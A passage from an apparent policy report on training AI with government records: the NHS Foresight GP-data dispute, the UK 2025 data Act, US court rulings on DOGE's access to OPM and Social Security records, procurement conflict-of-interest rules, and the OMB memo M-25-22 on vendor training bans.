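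That restriction caused the dispute. One of the datasets came from general practitioners (GPs). Each practice is the controller of its own patients' records, which means it is legally responsible for them (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). NHS England had collected the data during the pandemic for Covid-19 purposes. According to medConfidential's complaint to the British regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the data covered the entire coded GP history of every patient who had not opted out.

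The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known anyone was using these records to train AI. David Wrigley of the association told Pulse that doctors were unclear whether the sharing matched patients' expectations and followed the established process (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure nobody was using data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The doctors asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to a pause in June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed the matter.

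The researchers had a partial answer, since they were predicting outcomes of Covid-19. But Chris Tomlinson, who led the work, told The Independent that they were also testing whether the model could predict hospitalisation, death and the onset of more than 1,000 conditions. Some of these may be indirect effects of the virus, but patients still seem unlikely to expect a Covid-only collection to be used for a general test of medical prediction.

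The project's approval process was also disputed. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity, had been approving projects under a broad agreement dating from the pandemic. medConfidential found no sign in published minutes that NHS England's independent data advisers, or the group representing GPs, had reviewed Foresight. NHS England ended that process in June 2025. Its advisers examined the charity's other pending projects and declined to support most of them.

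Removing names did not take the records outside data protection law. medConfidential gave the example of a woman who has had three or more children. Her name and the children's birth dates have been removed, but the dates of her maternity care remain and are almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who recognises those dates can see the rest of her linked history.

The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through its critics. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO found that NHS England was the controller and that HDR UK, a charity, was not one, so the complaint against the charity lapsed. The campaigners dispute this, pointing to a research paper of August 2026 that tells people who want access to the data to contact the charity first. An entry in the ICO's log of information requests, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), records that the ICO withheld part of its correspondence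 with NHS England about the model.

According to the August paper, quoted by medConfidential, the team had trained several versions of Foresight, including one on the full dataset, before it lost access. The team had not yet asked to export any results. A 2026 government direction has since allowed wider reuse of the pandemic GP data. That could remove the original objection for future projects but does not show that the earlier training was within the rules. A July 2026 copy of the project page kept by NHS England still described Foresight as paused, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reported later that year that nobody had submitted it for approval.

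### Britain's 2025 Act

While NHS England was reviewing Foresight, Parliament changed the British compatibility test through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law in June of that year. The Act's key provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026).

The Act keeps factors much like those in the European test but adds a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible, including responding to emergencies, detecting crime and assessing tax. Training AI is not on the list, although ministers can add purposes by regulation. Research also counts as compatible if it meets the Act's safeguards. The Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. This definition gives a vendor experimenting with benefit letters a better argument that its work is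 research than a narrower, academic definition would, but routine product improvement is less likely to qualify.

Researchers may not use the provision to make decisions about particular people, except in approved medical research. Under the Act, a compatible purpose does not by itself make processing lawful, so a British agency in NAV's position would still need a legal basis for training. More detailed rules may follow, since ICO (2026) lists a code of practice on AI among its plans for the next 12 months.

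The new research rule would not have resolved the doctors' complaint about Foresight. NHS England had collected the GP records under directions that limited their use to Covid-19, and a finding that medical research is generally compatible with medical care does not remove such a specific limit.

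## Court rulings on access to federal records, 2025 and 2026

American courts considered whether federal agencies could give officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to whole databases. President Donald Trump created DOGE by Executive Order 14158 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order renamed an existing technology unit the US DOGE Service, moved it into the Executive Office of the President, and set up a temporary organisation within it that would end on 4 July 2026. DOGE was not a cabinet department, despite its name. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, led the effort.

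An executive order required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people and to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and IT systems, as far as the law allowed. An executive order can't override a statute, so agencies still needed a Privacy Act exception to show DOGE staff records about a person without that person's consent.

A second order, Executive Order 14243 of 20 March 2025, addressed what it called information silos. It required agency heads to give designated federal officials access to all unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse, and to allow agencies to share and consolidate those records. Agencies had 30 days to withdraw guidance that hindered this access or sharing and to report on regulations that did so, including their system of records notices. The order also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes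 that receive federal money, even when a private company holds the data, and to all unemployment records. Federal officials could therefore obtain the warehouse worker's claim, although the worker had dealt only with a state office. This order, too, applied only as far as the law allowed.

The government said it wanted the records to combat fraud and modernise its technology. Rogelberg (2026), in *Judge*, quotes Musk telling Fox News that the biggest vulnerability to fraud was that "these databases don't talk to each other". The need for modernisation was real. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, had admitted in 2023 that outdated technology was holding it back.

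The two reasons support different kinds of access. An official checking whether Social Security is paying a dead person needs that person's record, as Project Spectre's investigators did in the 1980s, but an engineer replacing old software can often work with anonymised data in a test system.

### Records in AI tools

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that DOGE staff at the Department of Education had put data from across the department into AI software, accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud, to look for spending to cut. The data included internal financial records and personal information about people who managed grants. The department replied that the staff were federal employees who had passed the necessary background checks.

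The Post described the use of a model to process the records (inference) and did not report that anyone had trained a model on them. Whether a vendor could train on the records later would depend on what its logs retained and what its contract allowed.

Later that month, NBC News reported that officials expected to use a language model to help judge whether federal workers' jobs were necessary. The model would process emails in which the workers, on OPM's instructions, had listed what they did in the past week. Musk denied that the exercise needed a language model. Other allegations, about Musk's chatbot Grok and the removal of Social Security data, mainly concern conflicts of interest.

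### Who is an employee, and what is a need?

Unions and other groups sued several agencies in February 2025 over DOGE's access to records. The agencies' main defence was the Privacy Act's need-to-know exception, so judges had to consider whether DOGE staff were employees of the agency that held the records and whether they needed the records for their duties.

| Records | Latest step | Has a court ruled on whether the access was lawful, beyond a preliminary finding? |
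|---|---|---|
| OPM | Summary judgment for the unions, October 2026 | Yes, it was unlawful; remedy undecided |
| Social Security | Appeals court ended the injunction, April 2026; the trial judge is still gathering evidence | No |
| Education, Treasury and OPM | Appeals court ended the injunction, August 2025; case returned to the trial judge, May 2026 | No |
| Labor, Health and Human Services, and the consumer finance regulator | Judge refused judgment to both sides, March 2026 | No |

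DOGE's staffing made the first condition hard to apply. Judge Denise Cote's June 2025 opinion in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* describes seven people whom OPM had formally appointed. Four of them received no pay from OPM, and several also worked for other agencies. One held posts at OPM, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Education at the same time, under an agreement among the three agencies.

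The government argued that a formal appointment made these people OPM employees. The unions considered them DOGE staff who answered to the White House. If the unions were right, OPM was disclosing records outside the agency and would have needed consent or another exception, such as a published routine use.

In Washington, Judge John Bates decided in March 2026 that he could not settle the same question without examining the facts more fully. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*, he found a real dispute over whether DOGE had arranged its staff's employment so that they did not belong to the agencies whose records they saw.

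Judges also disagreed about whether DOGE needed such access. When an appeals court suspended an early injunction covering Education, Treasury and OPM in April 2025, Judge Julius Richardson thought it plausible that people modernising an agency's software would need administrator-level access, including to its databases. Later that month the same court, with all its judges sitting, refused to suspend the Social Security injunction. Judge Robert King wrote that DOGE had more access than all but a few of the most trusted Social Security employees, and that the record showed "no need for such access", as Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) reported.

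Richardson asks whether the job could require the access, while King asks whether the agency has shown that it does. Because the Act has no compatibility test for an agency's own staff, King's approach makes the exception a much stricter limit on their access. Under Richardson's approach, an agency could describe almost any technical job broadly enough to cover every file.

### Whether anyone was harmed

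To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. The unions could not show that DOGE had published anyone's medical history or emptied a bank account, but they argued that opening the records to people with no right to see them was itself an injury. The closest traditional wrong is intrusion upon seclusion, which covers acts such as reading someone else's mail, whether or not the reader tells anyone.

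The government replied that the unions did not object to ordinary Social Security staff seeing the same records, so it could not matter which government employee looked. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, answered this argument in April 2026 in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). Judge Toby Heytens imagined a psychiatrist who asks a patient to write down their worst fears and then gives the journal to the office janitor, who reads it. The patient has suffered an injury even though the janitor and the psychiatrist work in the same office.

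Nine of the fifteen judges accepted this reasoning. They also rejected a mathematical argument that a panel of the same court had made in the earlier case about Education, Treasury and OPM. The panel had reasoned that plaintiffs who must win several independent issues need a very high chance on each. With a 75 per cent chance on each of five issues, the chance of winning all five is 0.75⁵, or about 24 per cent. The nine judges doubted that courts could usefully estimate such figures, and pointed out that legal issues are often not independent. For example, if a judge accepts the unions' account of what happened, that may help the unions on several issues.

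### The Social Security case

Judge Ellen Hollander, in Maryland, issued the Social Security injunction in April 2025. It let DOGE staff see only anonymised data, and only after training and vetting, according to MeriTalk. The agency had described projects to clean up death records and detect fraud, but Hollander was not convinced that these projects required unrestricted access to everyone's personal details.

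The Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 6 June 2025 while the appeal continued. Its short unsigned order allowed the DOGE team access to the records so that its members could do their work, but did not explain why the team needed the records or whether its members counted as agency employees. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson disagreed. Jackson argued that the government had not shown why it could not wait for the courts to decide whether the access was legal.

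In January 2026 the government corrected its account of the facts, conceding that DOGE associates might have improperly accessed sensitive data (GovExec, *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data*, 2026). In his opinion, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026), King read the correction as an admission of repeated violations of a temporary order Hollander had made before the injunction. He argued that it also undermined the claim that DOGE staff were ordinary employees under Social Security's supervision, because they had hidden their activities from the agency.

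The Fourth Circuit nevertheless ended the injunction on 10 April 2026, again by nine votes to six but with a different majority. Six of the majority thought the Supreme Court's order had already settled the matter. The other three, including Heytens, reasoned that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a court could not put right at the end of the case. They suggested that a court might later award money or order the agency to repair the damage. The six dissenters, led by King, would have kept the injunction.

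Money damages are a doubtful remedy after *FAA v. Cooper*, because most people whose files DOGE could open would have no financial loss to prove. A later court order to delete copies or close accounts is more realistic, but people who had already read the files would still know what was in them.

Heytens called the government's admissions "alarming" but considered himself limited to the evidence Hollander had when she issued the injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appellate Judges Trade Barbs Over Supreme Court Emergency Docket*. He left her free to consider new requests for relief. Four days later she ordered an inquiry into whether DOGE had disobeyed her orders, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. The government asked her to withdraw the order for the inquiry, and she refused on 26 June (Hollander, 2026, *AFSCME v. Social Security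 Administration*). No court has yet given a final ruling on whether Social Security broke the Privacy Act.

### How OPM opened its files

OPM is a successor to the Civil Service Commission, which released the payroll tapes for Project Match. Its systems hold information on tens of millions of current, former and would-be federal workers, including bank details, health insurance records and job applications. Workers cannot opt out. In 2015 hackers stole the agency's background-check information on more than 21 million people.

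On the evening of 20 January 2025, OPM's technical staff received what one account called a "911-esque call" asking them to give six people access. Over the next few weeks, the agency opened at least 14 systems to 17 DOGE staff and three of its own new leaders. Almost all the access was administrative, which can allow a user to alter or delete data, change code and erase the logs of their actions.

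OPM's emails from the time are the most damaging evidence on whether the engineers needed access. On 27 January its acting director, Charles Ezell, asked for urgent access for three engineers. He wrote that "we don't have immediate plans to change anything", but that they might have to move quickly if that changed. Ten days later, after The Washington Post reported on DOGE's access, the agency's technology chief, Greg Hogan, had the engineers' access to two of the largest personnel databases removed, writing that "we have never needed access" to them.

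OPM also neglected its own precautions. New staff must complete privacy training before they use its systems, but three of the engineers did not confirm completing it until 19 February, weeks after getting access. OPM gave the court no evidence that ten others had been appointed, vetted or trained.

Few of the 20 seem to have used their access. An OPM audit found that only four had logged in by 6 March, though it conflicts with an earlier audit and does not count data that career staff extracted for DOGE. The low number supports the government's argument that little harm occurred. It also makes it harder to argue that the 20 needed access, since most of them apparently did their jobs for six weeks without opening the records.

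### The ruling of 20 October 2026

The unions did not ask for money, so the Supreme Court's limits on damages did not block their suit. The Privacy Act does not let a court directly forbid an unlawful disclosure, and Cote had dismissed the unions' separate claims under that act. But the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions, and the unions used the breach of the Privacy Act to show that OPM's decision was unlawful.

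Cote granted a preliminary injunction in June 2025, and OPM chose not to appeal. On 20 October 2026 she granted the unions summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on their Administrative Procedure Act claims and left the remedy for a later ruling. According to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), she held that OPM had broken the Privacy Act's limit on disclosure and its duty to keep records secure. Mario Trujillo is a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions.

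On disclosure, Cote found that the DOGE staff had no job-related need for the personal information. She accepted that an administration may modernise its systems, but wrote that this "does not necessarily require access to confidential" personal information (quoted in Democracy Defenders Fund, *Big Win for Federal Workers*, 2026). Earlier modernisation projects had proceeded without it. In one at OPM, the technology unit that became the DOGE Service had worked on hiring software using only applicants' names and possibly their email addresses.

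She also found no evidence that modernisation was why OPM had granted such broad access so quickly. This goes further than finding the access excessive, because it means the government's stated reason did not match its officials' actions at the time. Her finding about need was enough to rule out the exception, even for people OPM had properly employed.

OPM breached its security duty because users lacked training and had too much access. Federal standards require least privilege, meaning each user gets only the access their task requires. OPM did nearly the opposite, although its own training materials taught the principle.

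The government's lawyers argued that later events had made the case moot, meaning that nothing remained for a court to decide. According to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026), they said that the recipients were OPM employees, that no DOGE agent could still see the plaintiffs' records, and that OPM had found no evidence of anyone extracting or improperly sharing them. OPM had also adopted new access rules, and DOGE's temporary organisation had expired in July.

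Cote disagreed. The improvements had tended to arrive just before deadlines in the lawsuit, which suggested to her that OPM was responding to the court more than changing its practice. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that the DOGE Service also still existed, so the end of its temporary organisation made a repeat less likely but still possible. She wrote of the original access that the defendants "barely defend its legality".

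The government won on one claim, as Cote rejected the unions' argument that the DOGE defendants had acted entirely outside their legal powers. The breach she found was therefore by OPM, which had handed over the records.

At the end of October 2026, Cote had yet to decide what remedy to order against OPM, and neither side was reported to have appealed. The unions want any copies that DOGE staff took deleted. They have also asked her to stop OPM from giving its own employees records on the grounds of a "need to be prepared" for future events, according to EFF's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government says no further order is justified.

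An order against access "to be prepared" would have the most lasting effect, because it would require OPM to identify a task before opening a file. The judgment already supports such a requirement, but other district judges do not have to follow it. Its facts were also unusually bad for the government, so an agency that trained its staff, limited their access and recorded its reasons could probably distinguish its case from this one.

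### Access and training

These cases concern who may open a record and do not decide whether someone with lawful access may use it to train a model. Suppose OPM properly assigns two vetted employees to improve its hiring software, and they need old applications to test it. Cote's reasoning might allow them to read the applications. If they then used the applications to train a model, a court would have to decide whether training is part of their duties and whether their need extends to every application in the database.

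A contractor's position is even less certain, because the need-to-know exception refers to an agency's own officers and employees. The remedies the unions seek target records and copies. If someone had trained a model on OPM's files in early 2025, closing their account would not change the model, and an order to delete copied data might not cover it.

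## Conflicts of interest among officials and contractors

People and companies with lawful access to government records can still use them for private gain. In the United States, criminal law and ethics rules restrain officials, while procurement rules restrain companies that sell to the government. Both sets of rules go much further than the 1988 rule that an inspector general may not chair a Data Integrity Board.

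### Rules for officials

The main criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal officials from taking a personal and substantial part in a particular government matter that they know affects their own finances. It also covers the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, or an organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. An official with a large stake in an AI company may not take part in choosing that company's model for an agency, unless a waiver or exemption applies. The statute also binds temporary staff classed as special government employees, as Elon Musk was while he led DOGE. Offenders can face fines or jail, but prosecutions are rare, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Richard Painter Quoted by Reuters About Musk’s Possible Conflict of Interest*.

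A separate ethics regulation, 5 CFR 2635.703, forbids federal employees to use nonpublic information to further their own private interests or anyone else's. This covers information they gain through their jobs that they know, or should know, is not available to the public. Tax returns and benefit claims clearly qualify. An official who secretly let a friend's company train a model on them would break this rule even if unpaid. But the regulation binds current employees, and agencies enforce it mainly through workplace discipline, so it does little to deter someone who has already left.

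The rules against misusing nonpublic information and against financial conflicts of interest do not stop an agency from openly deciding to let a vendor train on its records. Officials who sign such an agreement have not misused nonpublic information if the agency has the authority to release it, and they have no financial conflict unless they or someone close to them could gain.

### Rules for companies

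The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for buying goods and services, contains the rules on organizational conflicts of interest. *Subpart 9.5* (2026), in the edition that took effect in March, is meant to prevent biased judgement and unfair competitive advantage. The contracting officer, who manages the purchase for the agency, must identify significant conflicts and deal with them before awarding the contract. The agency's head or a senior delegate can waive the rules in writing.

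Case law sorts these conflicts into three kinds: unequal access to information, impaired objectivity and biased ground rules. In December 2022 Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which required the FAR to define all three, give examples and provide standard clauses. The agencies that write the FAR published a draft in the Federal Register in January 2025 (*Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2025). They had proposed new conflict rules once before, in 2011, and withdrew them ten years later.

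The 2025 draft soon stalled too. That year, the Trump administration began rewriting the whole FAR, mainly to remove requirements not based in statute. According to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a guide by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the new text did not adopt the draft conflict rule, and officials planned to issue a policy on the subject later. The rewrite made mostly minor changes to Part 9, which contains the existing conflict rules.

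Formal rulemaking began in June 2026 with the first of three planned releases, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) lists Part 3 among the affected parts, but not Part 9. The 2025 draft would have put the conflict rules in Part 3, but the Part 3 proposal deals with improper business practices and individuals' personal conflicts, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. In mid-2026, more than three years after the statute, contracting officers were therefore still using rules that do not define the three kinds of conflict.

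### An incumbent and its model

Suppose the Social Security Administration hires a company to tune a model on old disability claims so the model can draft questions for new applicants. Two years later, the agency invites bids for a larger system.

| Conflict | Definition in the 2025 draft, simplified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | The government gave a company information that other bidders lack and that would help it win | The company bids with a model tuned on claims its rivals have never seen |
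| Impaired objectivity | A company has an interest that could make its advice or work less than impartial | The agency asks the company how accurate its own model is |
| Biased ground rules | A company's work for the government materially influenced the requirements or scoring for another contract | The company writes the accuracy test for the new system and picks cases its model handles well |

The example of unequal access is the hardest to judge. The draft distinguishes an unfair advantage from the "natural advantage" of an incumbent, the company that already has the contract. An incumbent may use the knowledge and expertise it gained by doing the work, and a developer may benefit from its head start. The company could argue that its model is expertise in another form. A rival could reply that the agency supplied the claims, that nobody else could get them, and that the company can copy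 the model's parameters indefinitely, whereas human expertise depends on staff who may leave.

The rival has the better argument if the model's advantage comes mainly from the claims, and the company does if it comes from good engineering. The agency could find out by giving the same test to the tuned model and the untuned version. A large difference would suggest that access to the claims mattered.

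The rules now in force help the rival less. They specifically describe two unfair advantages: having proprietary information that an official released without authority, and having source selection information, such as details of competing bids, that other bidders lack. Disability claims fit neither description, and the company had permission to use them. The subpart tells contracting officers to look for conflicts beyond its examples, but an officer who wanted to exclude the company would have little specific text to rely on.

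Impaired objectivity is easier to recognise. A company that grades its own model has a reason to choose easy cases. It could also accidentally inflate the score by testing the model on claims used in training. Subpart 9.5 requires safeguards when a contractor evaluates its own offers, but an accuracy report on a model already in use is not an offer. The 2025 draft lists a contractor's review of its own products under an existing contract as a likely conflict.

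An agency can largely avoid this conflict by doing the evaluation itself. Under Nevada's contract with Google, state workers judge whether the tool's rulings are correct. An agency can also withhold some claims from the vendor and use them for testing. If an agency ignores the conflict, a losing bidder may be able to challenge the award. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts reports that in November 2025, in *Castro & Company*, GAO upheld a protest over impaired objectivity and stressed that agencies must document how they investigate such conflicts.

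Subpart 9.5's restrictions on biased ground rules have a gap that matters for AI. A company that helps write a work statement, the description of the job that others will bid on, normally may not supply the resulting system, but a company that took part in the development and design work is exempt. The company that built the disability model could try to claim this exemption, although it has the most to gain from a slanted test.

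A contractor's other customers can also create a conflict. In one of the subpart's examples, a contractor that helps a regulator process licence applications should not advise the applicants during that work or for a reasonable time afterwards. By the same reasoning, a company that tunes a model on unemployment claims should not sell it to employers who contest such claims.

Unlike the current Subpart 9.5, which applies to any kind of purchase, the draft would exempt contracts for commercial products, though not for commercial services. A company that tunes and runs a model for an agency is probably providing a service and so would not be exempt. A company that sells a licence for ready-made software might be, even if its product later collects and learns from what officials type.

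### Firewalls, disclosure and exclusion

In procurement, a firewall keeps information from people who should not have it, through measures such as separate offices, restricted computer access and nondisclosure agreements. Firewalls work well when the advantage is something employees know or can look up. In the disability example, however, the bidding team could obey every restriction, never open a claim, and still offer a product improved by training on the claims.

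The firewall would have to cover the model's parameters as well as the records, and the company would need to set it up before training. This is practical if the company stores the tuning in a separate file, as the method used in Colorado allows, because it can then restrict access to the file or give it to the agency. A firewall is much harder to set up once the company has used the claims to train a general model that all its customers share.

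Under the 2025 draft, if a bidder has already gained an unfair advantage, the contracting officer should consider other methods, such as sharing the information with every bidder. This would be a sensible remedy for a leaked cost estimate. Sharing disability claims would also make competition fairer, but it would give more companies access to people's medical histories, and the Privacy Act might forbid it. A better option is to let every bidder tune and test a model inside the agency's secure environment. If the agency owns the first model, it could also let them all use it there.

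Disclosure would help an agency find an advantage, though it would not remove it. The draft would make bidders state whether they or their affiliates had unequal access to information and whether any firewall had failed. The question covers past access, so it would apply to a company that had deleted the claims but kept the model. An honest answer would help because an agency usually cannot tell what a finished product was trained on. Without one, the contracting officer may be unable to disqualify a bidder, because the draft requires "hard facts" rather than mere suspicion.

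Excluding a company from later contracts works best when the risk is biased advice. Thomson Reuters (2025) describes a contractor that advised the Department of Veterans Affairs under a clause barring it from supplying any services it recommended. The Court of Federal Claims saw "no obvious incentive" for the contractor to recommend its own services. A similar clause would remove the disability contractor's main reason to slant the accuracy test.

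Exclusion is less effective against an advantage stored in a model. Subpart 9.5 requires every such restriction to end after a reasonable period, either on a set date or when a particular event occurs. The company would still have the model's parameters when the restriction ended, though the model might be out of date by then. Because the restriction applies to government contracts, the company could sell the model to private customers in the meantime.

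The subpart protects companies' proprietary information better than it protects disability applicants. A contractor that sees other firms' proprietary information while advising the government must agree with those firms to use it only for the purpose for which they provided it, for as long as it remains proprietary. This strict purpose limitation would seem to rule out training a commercial model on the information. The subpart gives disability applicants no similar protection, although an agency can add a contract clause that bans training on its records. Such a clause also addresses unequal access better than the usual remedies, because it applies before a model is trained.

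### DOGE and Grok

In 2025 Musk was both a government official and the owner of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In a letter of 16 April, published by the Office of Rep. Beyer (2025), dozens of members of Congress cited press reports that a DOGE staff member had built an AI assistant for colleagues using xAI's Grok-2 model. The staff member reportedly also worked for SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, and hosted the assistant on a personal website. The members asked the Office of Management and Budget whether anyone had used nonpublic government data to train Grok.

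In May, Reuters reported more extensive use in an article that InnovationAus republished as *Musk’s DOGE expand Grok AI in US govt, raising concerns*. One person with knowledge of DOGE's work said its staff were using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data and prepare reports. Two others said DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to use Grok, although the department had not approved it. Reuters could not determine what data DOGE had entered, how it had set up the custom version or whether DHS staff had followed the instruction.

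The article did not report that xAI had trained a model on government records. Experts told Reuters that this could happen, and that Musk could gain access to valuable contracting data or an unfair advantage over other AI suppliers. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a privacy group, feared that data would leak back to xAI. If DOGE ran the custom version on a government server with no link to the company, xAI may have received nothing. If the custom version sent each question to xAI's servers, the company could have logged the data. xAI said on its website that it might monitor users for "specific business purposes".

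A DHS spokesperson denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular tool, but did not answer further questions. Musk, xAI and the White House did not respond to Reuters. The Defense Department, which Reuters had asked about monitoring of its staff's computers, said nobody had directed its DOGE team to use any AI tool, including Grok. Neither denial addresses the main allegation, that DOGE used Grok for its own analysis.

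Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said Musk could have violated the criminal statute if he was directly involved in decisions to use Grok. If DOGE staff promoted Grok without his involvement, perhaps to please him, Painter said that would be an ethical problem but not a breach of the statute. The report did not establish that Musk took part in those decisions. The law is weak here because subordinates can benefit an official's company without being told to.

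In July 2025 Musk's company xAI won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The contract confirms that xAI had a financial interest in federal purchases of AI, but it is poor evidence that DOGE's use of Grok gave the company an advantage, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received contracts with the same maximum value (Fortune, 2025).

### The alleged removal of Social Security databases

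In January 2026, a whistleblower made a complaint about a software engineer who had worked for DOGE at the Social Security Administration, where he had approved access to the agency's data. The engineer joined a government contractor in October 2025. According to the complaint, he told colleagues there that he had two restricted databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive. Kornfield, Dwoskin and Rein (2026) reported the complaint in The Washington Post on 10 March, in *Whistleblower claims ex-DOGE member says he took Social Security data*.

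The databases, Numident and the Master Death File, cover more than 500 million living and dead people and include their Social Security numbers, birth dates, citizenship and parents' names. The engineer allegedly asked for help moving data to his own computer and said he wanted to remove personal details there before loading the rest into the company's systems. The complaint does not allege that he succeeded, and the Post's account does not mention training AI.

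The engineer's lawyer told the Post that his client denied all wrongdoing. The company investigated for two days and concluded that the claims were unsubstantiated. The agency said it had found no evidence for them, and a spokesperson later called them false. An agency official also disputed a claim that the engineer had kept his work laptop and his access to agency systems. The Post spoke to the whistleblower and read the complaint, but could not independently confirm the accusations.

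The agency's denial deserves some caution. In September 2025, after its former chief data officer alleged that DOGE staff had unsafely copied Numident to a cloud system, the agency said its database remained secure. In the January 2026 filing correcting its account to the court, the government admitted that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an unauthorised private service, according to the Office of Rep. Larson's *New Social Security whistleblower alleges DOGE worker improperly accessed data* (2026). The filing also described an encrypted file sent to DOGE associates outside the agency, which the agency believed contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. These separate incidents do not show that the engineer took anything.

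The agency's inspector general told congressional leaders on 6 March that the office was reviewing the complaint, NPR reported (Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond, 2026, *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*). The office also passed the complaint to GAO, which was already auditing DOGE's access to data across the government and gave no date for its report. In a letter of 9 March, Garcia (2026), the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, demanded a comprehensive investigation and a briefing within two weeks, and Democrats on the committee widened their own inquiry. Neither the inspector general nor GAO had published findings by mid-March 2026.

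If the allegation is true, removing personal details would not have made it lawful to take the databases. The agency's former acting commissioner told the Post that sharing Numident data with unauthorised third parties is illegal, whether through the cloud or on a thumb drive. The contractor might also have a conflict of interest under the 2025 draft, which treats information obtained through a former government employee as a possible source of unequal access. But the draft's examples are rivals' trade secrets and details of competing bids, and the draft would apply only if the databases helped the company win a contract.

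## Contract rules on training with government data, 2024 to 2026

The most direct American restrictions on training AI with government records are in procurement documents, which set the terms on which agencies buy software.

In 2024 the Biden White House issued M-24-18, a memorandum on buying AI responsibly. The Trump administration replaced it on 3 April 2025 with M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The provision on training in M-25-22 is under the heading of intellectual property and government data, separate from the paragraph on privacy. It therefore treats the records mainly as government property.

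### What M-25-22 restricts

Under M-25-22, agencies should ensure that their contracts permanently prohibit vendors from using nonpublic agency data, or the results that a system produces, to "further train publicly or commercially available AI algorithms" without the agency's explicit consent. Unlike conflict-of-interest restrictions, which lapse, this ban continues after the contract ends. Because consent must be explicit, an agency's failure to change a default setting should not count as consent.

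If the Social Security Administration buys a chatbot to summarise disability claims, the provision bars the vendor from using the claims that staff enter, or the summaries, to train the version it sells to everyone. The provision does not stop the vendor from training a model for the agency's sole use, which the agency may want. It also does not clearly cover a private model that the vendor keeps for its own research. The vendor could use that private model to generate thousands of invented claims, then train its commercial product on them. Lawyers could argue over whether that counts as training on agency data.

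The provision also covers only training. The vendor's engineers could read the summaries that officials rejected, work out why the chatbot failed and rewrite its instructions, which would improve the product for other customers without training it on any claims. Another item in the memo's list partly addresses this by saying that vendors should collect and keep agency information only when the contract's purposes reasonably require it. Because the provision concerns "inputted" data, a contractor that received a copy of the claims for an audit could argue that nobody had entered them into an AI system the agency was buying.

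The memo does not apply to the intelligence agencies, to components of national security systems, or to most AI bought for research. It also excludes common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, and AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while doing other work. Its privacy paragraph is broader in one respect, because it requires agencies to have contract terms ensuring compliance with privacy law whenever a contractor uses AI on personal information.

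M-25-22 instructs agencies, so a vendor is bound only once the agency has put the training ban into its contract. In the copy of the memo held by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Memo 25-22*, 2025), agencies "must" include appropriate terms on the use of government data, but their internal processes only "should" address a list of items that includes the training ban. The memo applies to contracts whose solicitations were issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo itself. It also applies to an older contract once the agency exercises an option to extend it after that date. Until the agency does so, the older contract can continue without the ban.

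### From personal consent to agency consent

Under M-25-22, only the agency has to consent to training on its data. In 1973, HEW's committee wanted to require each person's consent to a new use of their records, but a year later Congress required only a published notice. M-25-22 does not itself require an agency that consents to training to publish a notice or its decision, tell the people in the records, or judge whether training is compatible with the reason it collected the data. The memo also does not specify which official may consent or on what grounds.

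The ban and its exception both operate "consistent with applicable law", so an agency cannot use its consent under the memo to authorise a disclosure that the Privacy Act forbids. Agencies must also involve their senior privacy officials early in any purchase of AI that will handle personal information.

Requiring an agency's consent to train on its records protects the people in those records only if the agency is willing to refuse. An agency is in a better position to refuse than a disability applicant who needs the money, because it has lawyers and a large budget and can refuse on behalf of millions of people at once. But its interests differ from theirs. If a vendor offers a discount in return for training rights, the agency saves money while the applicants bear the risk that their medical details will surface in a commercial product.

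### The first draft of the GSA clause

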